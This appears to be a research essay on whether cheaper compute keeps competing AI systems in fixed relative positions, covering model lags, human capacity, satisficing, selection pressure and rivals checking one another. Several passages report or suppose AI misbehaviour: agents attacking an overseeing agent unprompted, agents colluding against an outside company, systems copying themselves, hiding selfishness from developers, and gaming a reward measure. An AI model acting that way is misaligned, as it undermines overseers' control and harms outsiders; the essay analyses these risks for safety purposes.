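Faster growth would increase the leader's advantage even if the lag stayed at four months. If growth sped up from fivefold to 25-fold a year, a four-month lead would amount to a factor of 2.9 instead of 1.7, and the leader would win 75 per cent of the time.

The lag can also grow, and the most discussed reason is that AI systems now help to build their successors. Suppose that the leader, with the better assistant, keeps growing fivefold a year while the follower manages only fourfold. After three years the ratio is

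1.71 · (5/4)³ ≈ 3.3

The leader then wins 77 per cent of the time, and the follower has fallen nine months behind. In this case the trend itself makes the premise about growth rates false, because each side's rate of growth depends on how much it already has.

The strength of this effect depends on whether followers have to rely on their own models. If the leader sells its best model as soon as it is ready, researchers at every company can use it, and the leader loses most of its advantage in research speed. It keeps that advantage if it holds the model back for a year. Closed developers have already begun to restrict some models for safety reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models best at exploiting security holes. Those rules concern computer security rather than AI research, but they show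 that leaders can restrict access to their models.

A single model can also open a gap suddenly. Epoch AI combined about fifteen computer security tests and judged Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, a major advance in writing exploits, the programs that make use of a security hole. AISI counted it and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen, and cautioned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat them. Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models when it was tested in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best closed models got past step 28.

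By August the Chinese developer Z.ai had a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security holes, but trailed both on a test of exploiting them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind across many tests. So the April jump did not start a runaway lead, at least within half a year, but it may have undone part of the narrowing that AISI had measured. A lag that moves between four and ten months fits the weak version of the Red Queen conclusion much better than the strong one.

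### People whose capacity stays the same

A person reads at about the same speed every year, and an office with twelve clerks can check about as many applications next year as this year unless it hires more clerks or changes how they work. If an AI system competes with such people, its compute A grows while their capacity B stays fixed. Under the ratio form, the odds A^r/B^r then rise without limit, unlike in the contests between developers.

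Suppose the two sides start level, the exponent r is 1 and the AI system's compute grows fivefold a year. The person wins 17 per cent of the time after one year, 4 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after three. A smaller exponent slows the decline but does not stop it. With the 0.55 that Neumann and Gros measured for Connect Four, the person still wins 7 per cent of the time after three years.

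Software maintainers have faced a mild form of this problem. An AI system can write a bug report in moments, but a person has to find out whether the bug exists. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says such reports took a lot of effort to respond to. Even if the senders mean no harm, a team that can check 20 reports a day but receives 100 will leave 80 unread, including some that may describe real bugs.

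An institution can also fall behind because of its schedule. When a company finds a hole in its software, it writes a fix, but the fix may be public for days or weeks before users receive it as an update. During that time, an attacker can study the fix to learn where the hole is. This used to take scarce experts, but Anthropic reports that recent models have largely removed that limit. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the updates reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. As compute gets cheaper, that price will probably fall, but the delay before users get a fix will stay the same unless someone decides to shorten it.

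The ratio form is too pessimistic about people in some contests. In noughts and crosses, a careful person can always draw against any computer. Rules can also limit the advantage compute gives. A court can cap the length of filings so that a fast writer can't overwhelm a slow reader, and a chess federation can ban computers from its tournaments. A person also needs no compute to refuse an offer, which is one reason the agents that held the budget did so well in the bargaining games. None of this helps when the contest is open-ended and the person has to respond to each new move.

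### Delegating to an AI system

The obvious reply is that people can get AI systems of their own, in which case both sides of the contest benefit from cheaper compute.

Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, so the monthly rate rose about fourteenfold. Mozilla credits both more capable models and better ways of using them, which filter out false reports before they reach a person. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that the industry had until then "fought security to a draw", and predicts that defenders can now win decisively.

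The prediction may be too hopeful, because programmers keep adding code, and new code has new holes. If a program had a fixed number of holes, a defender could find them all, and the attacker's compute would then be useless, much as it is against a perfect Hex player. A count of fixes also doesn't show how many holes remain. Mozilla has expert engineers and had early access to an unusually capable model, which few institutions can expect. Still, its experience shows that an institution's capacity need not stay fixed.

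The benefit of delegating depends first on the age of the system used. The table assumes that a rival's compute grows fivefold a year, that the rival starts level with an unaided person, and that r is 1. One person never delegates. Another always uses a system with the compute the rival had a year earlier. A third buys a new system every four years, each equal to the rival's at the time.

| Year | Never delegates | Always a year behind | Replaces every four years |
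|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 17% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 17% | 50% |

A person whose delegate keeps improving, even a year late, stays at a fixed disadvantage instead of falling further behind. Someone with an ordinary computer may be able to keep to that one-year lag, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less. The third column is more typical of a school or hospital that buys software on a long contract. In the second half of each cycle, such a buyer does much worse than the person who is always a year behind.

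Access can matter more than money. The restrictions on the strongest security models are meant to favour defenders, and AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the closed ones to prepare. A small charity that doesn't know it has to register for access doesn't get that time. The restrictions also hinder attackers, but only until an open model catches up, because people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them, as AISI notes. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing with selected security companies, which is too short for a firm that takes a month to install an update.

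Falling prices help, but what matters is the price of a delegate that can compete with today's rivals. A tenant arguing with a landlord's AI system gains little from a model that would have been excellent two years ago. If each side can spend what it likes, the one with more at stake will usually buy more compute, but the tenant may well have more to lose and less money to spend.

A delegate may also fail to act in its user's interest without the user noticing. In Anthropic's experiment with its employees' belongings, the people with the weaker model got worse deals and did not notice. If a user checks every decision, his reading speed again sets the pace, and the delegate's extra compute is wasted. If he checks none, he depends on the company that built the delegate, which may have interests of its own. An open model removes part of that dependence because, as AISI points out, a user can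 run it privately and the provider cannot change or withdraw it. But open models are several months behind the best closed ones, and their decisions are no easier to check.

Delegating to an AI system can therefore restore something like the Red Queen pattern, but a person keeps pace only if he can obtain the system, keep it up to date and trust it. The premise that rivals gain at the same rate holds only for people who meet these conditions.

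### Tasks with no rival

Proving a theorem may be very hard, but it does not get harder when the mathematician buys a faster computer. The same is true of designing an enzyme to break down a plastic, because neither numbers nor plastics adapt to the people working on them. For such tasks, the first premise of the Red Queen argument, that rivals are a large part of what makes the environment hard, is false.

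An Epoch AI test illustrates progress in this case. It measures visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. AI models' scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in the ten months to September 2026. Open models trailed closed ones by about seven months, but this lag did not make the task any harder for them.

UK AISI and CAISI use a scale like the Elo rating, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The scale in effect treats tasks as opponents that never improve. The rise took the odds from 28:72 to 80:20, a roughly tenfold increase, or about 400 points. It cut the share of errors from 72 per cent to 20, whereas a gain shared equally by all rivals would not change their results against each other.

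This test is small and cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better training methods. But it does show that absolute capability can rise quickly without an opposing gain to offset it.

Researchers replace tests once models do well on them, but a new test does not take away a model's old abilities. A model that scores 80 per cent on this year's test may score 20 on next year's, and the chart of its scores will then look like a Red Queen race. Yet the model can still work out where the screws go in a wardrobe, and anyone who needs one assembled still benefits. An opponent that adapts does take something away. When a company closes a security hole, the attack that used it stops working, however good the attacker has become. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by giving the new model the old task again, because it will keep its higher score on a fixed test but will still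 beat only the old version of a rival.

Many tests of skill in adversarial fields are fixed in this sense. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that gets further in this network has improved in absolute terms, but its chance of breaking into a company that defends itself with the same generation of AI may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

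Companies often compete with each other on tasks that have no opponent, such as finding a new drug. If two drug companies are racing to patent the same molecule, equal growth in their compute can make a discovery more likely without helping either company beat the other. Patients don't care which company makes the discovery, so cheaper compute can help them even when it doesn't help the companies.

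The settings differ mainly in how one would answer two questions about whatever stands in the agent's way.

| Setting | Does the other side adapt? | Does its compute grow as fast? | What cheaper compute does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers against each other | Yes | Roughly | All improve, and the lead changes hands |
| Closed models against open ones | Yes | Roughly, some months behind | The leader's edge lasts, and grows if the trend speeds up |
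| AI systems against people with up-to-date delegates | Yes | Yes, after a delay | The people have a fixed disadvantage |
| AI systems against unaided people | Slowly | No | The AI systems' odds keep rising in open-ended contests |
| Attackers against a fixed update schedule | Only if someone changes it | No | The attackers gain |
| Theorems, enzymes and furniture | No | It has none | The whole gain remains |

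## What a fixed relative position implies for satisficing and risk

If the Red Queen argument is right, the relative standing of the leading AI systems stays fixed however cheap compute gets. There are two reasons to hope this would make them safer. A system that is still limited compared with its rivals might go on satisficing, and so never pursue a slightly wrong goal to its extreme. And if one system began to do serious harm, its rivals might be strong enough to stop it, because none of them would have fallen behind.

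A measure often tracks the goal it stands in for until someone optimizes it hard, which is why the extreme matters. If a company rewards its software for the number of customer complaints it closes, a weak program will answer the easy ones. A much stronger program might find a way to close complaints without answering them. Although rivalry fixes a program's position relative to other programs, its effect on customers depends on its absolute capability.

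### Two fishing fleets

A simple model of a fishery shows how large the difference can be. If nobody fishes, a stock of S tonnes grows each year by

g · S · (1 − S/K)

Here g is the growth rate when fish are scarce, and K is the largest stock the water can feed. Boats catch q · E · S tonnes a year, where E is the number of boats and q is the share of the stock that one boat catches. The stock settles where the catch equals the growth, which gives

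S = K(1 − qE/g)

Suppose K is 1,000 tonnes, g is 0.5, and a northern and a southern fleet have 10 boats each, so E is 20. Both fleets can buy better sonar, which raises q.

| q of the northern and southern fleets | Stock | Northern catch | Southern catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 400 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.025 and 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

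When both fleets double their efficiency, each still takes half the catch, so their relative position doesn't change. But the fish stock falls from 600 tonnes to 200, and both fleets catch less than before. A villager who fishes from the shore with the same line catches a third of what he used to. If the fleets' efficiency rises by another quarter, the stock falls to zero.

Neither fleet did anything extreme. Both kept the same number of boats, and neither looked for the best possible way to fish. The northern fleet bought sonar because sonar would raise its catch from 60 tonnes to 80. The southern fleet would then catch 40 tonnes with or without sonar, but buying it restored the fleet's half share.

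Competition can also help outsiders, as when two drug companies race to a discovery that patients need. Both good and bad effects on outsiders depend on what the competitors can do in total, which a fixed relative position doesn't limit.

Satisficing could have saved the fish. If each fleet had stopped at its old catch of 60 tonnes, better sonar would only have shortened the working day, and the stock would have stayed at 600. This works because 60 tonnes is a fixed amount, whereas a fleet that is satisfied when it catches as much as the other fleet has no fixed limit.

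### A rising standard of good enough

Simon let the aspiration level move with experience, which raises the question of how competition changes it. The economist Armen Alchian's answer at first seems to favour the hopeful view. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he argued that firms can't use profit maximization as a guide when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. He also argued that they don't need to maximize profits to succeed: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." As in a race, the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing.

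Alchian also doubted that trial and error would lead firms to the optimum. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. If the environment keeps changing, a firm can't compare the results of different actions and can tell only whether a result is tolerable. This is very close to Simon's division of outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Rivals that keep improving are one cause of such change.

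Competition can leave room for satisficing, but what counts as good enough depends on the actual competitors. An agent can make less than its full effort only as long as its rivals do the same.

Suppose two firms test product designs, whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each firm accepts the first design that scores at least 80. This takes five tests on average, and the accepted design scores 90 on average. The firm with the better design wins the customer, so each wins half the time. If testing becomes ten times cheaper and one firm raises its threshold to 98, its rival wins only 5 per cent of the time until it raises its own threshold to match. Both then run 50 tests on average, for the same money as before, and their designs average 99. Each firm again wins half the time. Both still accept the first design that meets their threshold, but that threshold is now close to the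 maximum score.

Suppose one design in every hundred gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the test, as the complaint-closing program did. With a threshold of 80, about 5 per cent of accepted designs are cheats. With a threshold of 98, about a third are, because few honest designs score that high. The firms have run into the problem of extreme optimization even though both satisfice and neither has gained on the other. The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on the cheats scoring near the top. If honest designs could score far above any cheat, a high enough threshold would screen the cheats out.

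Economists have read Alchian in both ways. Econlib's account of his work describes the surviving firms as those whose managers came close to maximizing profits, by luck or by design. *One analogy can hide another*, a 2009 history of Alchian's paper, reports that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization claim it as support. Alchian himself thought that survival and maximization are equivalent under perfect competition only if one makes a very implausible assumption. In the example with the designs, the two readings differ only in how hard the rivals search.

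### Does selection favour maximizers?

A firm can raise its own threshold, but selection can have the same effect by removing whatever falls short. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection: agents differ from each other, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread more than others. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options, and sooner or later one of them will give it an advantage.

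Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A selfish agent needn't be a maximizer, since it could settle for the first adequate way of getting itself copied. Hendrycks comes closest to a claim about maximizing when he says that selection can make agents behave as though they were trying to maximize their own spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on his argument and warns that people may struggle to keep control of an ecosystem of competing AIs, which makes competition a source of the danger rather than a check on it.

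But selection doesn't always favour the better optimizer. Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, added a fourth move, D, to a version of rock-paper-scissors. Some players always play D, and so do their offspring. The others are optimizers, who play the best reply to the previous generation's moves. Payoffs are numbers of offspring. A D player gets 0 against another D player and 1.1 against an optimizer. An optimizer gets 0.1 against a D player and 1 against another optimizer, since all optimizers choose the same move.

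D is a foolish move, because choosing at random among the other three would earn more against every opponent. Yet if half the population plays D, a D player averages ½ · 0 + ½ · 1.1 = 0.55, and an optimizer averages ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 1 = 0.55. If the share of D players falls to 40 per cent, D players meet optimizers more often and average 0.66 against the optimizers' 0.64, so the share of D players rises again and the two types coexist in equal numbers indefinitely.

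This disproves the general claim that optimizers must drive out everyone else, but it doesn't show that satisficers would survive. The D players have no threshold and just repeat one move, and the optimizers naively expect the last generation's play to continue. Dekel and Scotchmer also proved that moves like D die out if players can inherit random mixtures of moves and every mixture is present at the start. A developer can copy a program that randomizes as easily as any other program, so foolish moves may be less likely to survive in software.

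*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) gives a different reason why individual maximizers might lose. In its example, animals nest either in a valley, where the young survive only in sunshine, or on a plateau, where they survive only in rain. The sun shines 75 per cent of the time, so an individual does best to choose the valley. But a type that always chooses the valley disappears the first time it rains. The type that grows fastest chooses the valley 75 per cent of the time and the plateau otherwise.

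This result requires every animal to face the same weather. If each had its own weather, the type that always chose the valley would win. Thousands of copies of one trading program that all make the same bet are like animals in a single valley, so selection might favour programs that vary their bets. This gives little reason to expect less extreme optimization, though, because the varied behaviour itself maximizes the type's long-run growth. Brennan and Lo also showed that intelligence stays bounded under selection if it is costly, but cheaper compute reduces one of those costs.

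### Breeding AI systems

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to an earlier step in Hendrycks' argument. They accept that AI development can meet his three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced docile dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. AI developers likewise decide which systems to copy and release, and they can select against selfishness.

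Market pressure doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than a reactor and its developers understand its inner workings less well.

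An AI system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this scenario assumes the system is already selfish, so it can't explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair reply to the evolutionary argument, but the danger remains because, as they accept, selfishness could have arisen in some other way. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human control.

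This gives little reason to expect satisficing. A racehorse breeder controls every mating and still selects for speed, because his horses have to beat other people's horses. If customers choose AI systems by how well they do against rival systems, developers will breed them to outperform rivals, and such systems can still be docile towards their owners. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

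In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close AI was to the dangerous kind of evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests, but would occur about 100 times a day in a system used a million times a day.

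The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, but say this is not yet a result of evolution. The two sides disagree mostly about how soon developers could lose control of the copying. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

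### How to recognize a satisficer

The hopeful inference also assumes that we can tell whether a trained system satisfices. A neural network usually has no explicit threshold for what counts as good enough, and its developers trained it to get the highest average reward they could. It still falls short of the maximum, but so does a chess program with a short search. We wouldn't call that program a satisficer, because it plays the best move it can find and would play a better one if it had more time.

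Whether an agent seems to be satisficing depends on what we measure. A Go program that earns the same reward for every win has no reason to prefer winning by thirty points to winning by half a point, so it seems easily satisfied if we measure points. But it may give up ten points to raise its chance of winning from 98 to 99 per cent, because it is maximizing that chance.

A better test is to change the compute and the rivals separately and watch how good an option the system holds out for:

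| Change | Limited maximizer | Satisficer with a fixed threshold | Satisficer whose threshold follows its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute, same rivals | Finds better options | Same quality, reached sooner | Same quality, reached sooner |
| Better rivals, same compute | No change | No change | Holds out for better options |
| More compute and better rivals | Finds better options | Same quality, reached sooner | Finds better options |

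The last row shows the situation in the Red Queen argument, where a satisficer whose threshold rises with its rivals' performance behaves like a maximizer whose limits are loosening. Only a system with a fixed threshold keeps behaving as it did before, and it is the most likely to lose its customers. A developer who wants to know which kind of system they have therefore needs to test it against old rivals as well as current ones.

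### When rivals check one another

The other half of the hopeful view is that rivals might keep any one system from doing much damage, even if every system were a relentless maximizer. This requires that the rivals notice the harm, lose something from the harm, can act in time, and respond by stopping it. The southern fleet did respond to the northern one, but by buying the same sonar, which cut the stock from 400 tonnes to 200.

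*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, names three ways groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It lists seven factors that raise the risk, including selection pressures. Rivals can check each other only within a fairly narrow range between collusion and conflict, because they have to oppose each other enough to prevent abuse but not so much that the fight does the damage. In one of the report's case studies, agents attacked an overseeing agent without being prompted to, so a system meant to check others can become a target.

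Equal growth can make it easier for rivals to combine against an outsider. Suppose three AI-run companies have strengths of 4, 3 and 3, a public regulator has a strength of 3, and any group with more than half of the total strength of 13 decides the outcome. The strongest company needs an ally, and the regulator is as useful to it as either of the other companies. If all three companies double their strength to 8, 6 and 6 while the regulator stays at 3, the total rises to 23. Any two companies then have a majority, but the regulator and any one company do not. The companies' strengths relative to each other haven't changed, but the regulator can no longer affect any outcome.

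The companies might not combine, since they may distrust each other and each could gain by betraying the rest. But pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without communicating. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also cooperated in an attack on an outside company, though they all came from one developer.

Competition can also lead rivals to drop their own precautions. Hendrycks expects companies to check AI outputs carefully at first, then remove the checks in the name of efficiency after months or years without needing a correction. The ratio form of a contest shows why a company might do this even if it would prefer that nobody did.

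Suppose two firms, each with 100 units of compute, compete for a $100 million prize, and precautions take up 20 of a firm's units. If only one firm takes precautions, it wins 80/180, or 44 per cent, of the time. If the winner skipped precautions, there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident that costs it $20 million and everyone else $1 billion.

| Who takes precautions | Expected profits | Expected harm to others |
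|---|---|---|
| Both firms | $50 million each | None |
| One firm | $44 million for the careful firm, $54 million for the other | $56 million |
| Neither firm | $49 million each | $100 million |

Each firm does better by skipping precautions, whatever the other does, but if both skip them, both end up slightly worse off than if both had been careful. Their chances of winning are equal in the first and last rows. Outsiders bear almost all of the added harm. If the winner had to pay for the whole accident, neither of two careful firms would gain by becoming careless. The liability laws that Boudry and Friederich mention could work this way.

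Cheaper compute can make precautions easier or harder to keep. If precautions always take 20 units of compute and each firm's total grows to 1,000, a firm that is careful alone still wins 49.5 per cent of the time, so being careful barely lowers its chance of winning. If the precaution is a person who reads every decision, the wait puts the firm further behind as its rival speeds up. Firms in a race are therefore more likely to keep automated checks than human ones, provided that somebody can trust the automated checks.

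### What survives of the hopeful view

A fixed relative position would help against one kind of catastrophe, in which a single AI system outgrows all the others and then acts unchecked. If no system can pull ahead, that can't happen, however capable the systems become. But this requires the strong version of the Red Queen conclusion, in which rivals fully offset each gain. If they offset only nine-tenths of it, a lead still builds up over repeated doublings of compute and may eventually become large enough to matter. A fixed relative position would also offer no protection if one system could already dominate the rest.

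It gives much less protection against harm the systems do together, as the fleets did, or against harm to people whose strength doesn't grow with the systems' strength. In those cases the hopeful view holds only if thresholds stay fixed when rivals improve, and competition tends to move them. A fishing quota, a cap on the size of a trade or a rule that makes firms pay for accidents can hold a threshold in place. But such a rule would also restrain a system with no rivals, so the safety would come from the rule and its enforcement rather than from the Red Queen race.
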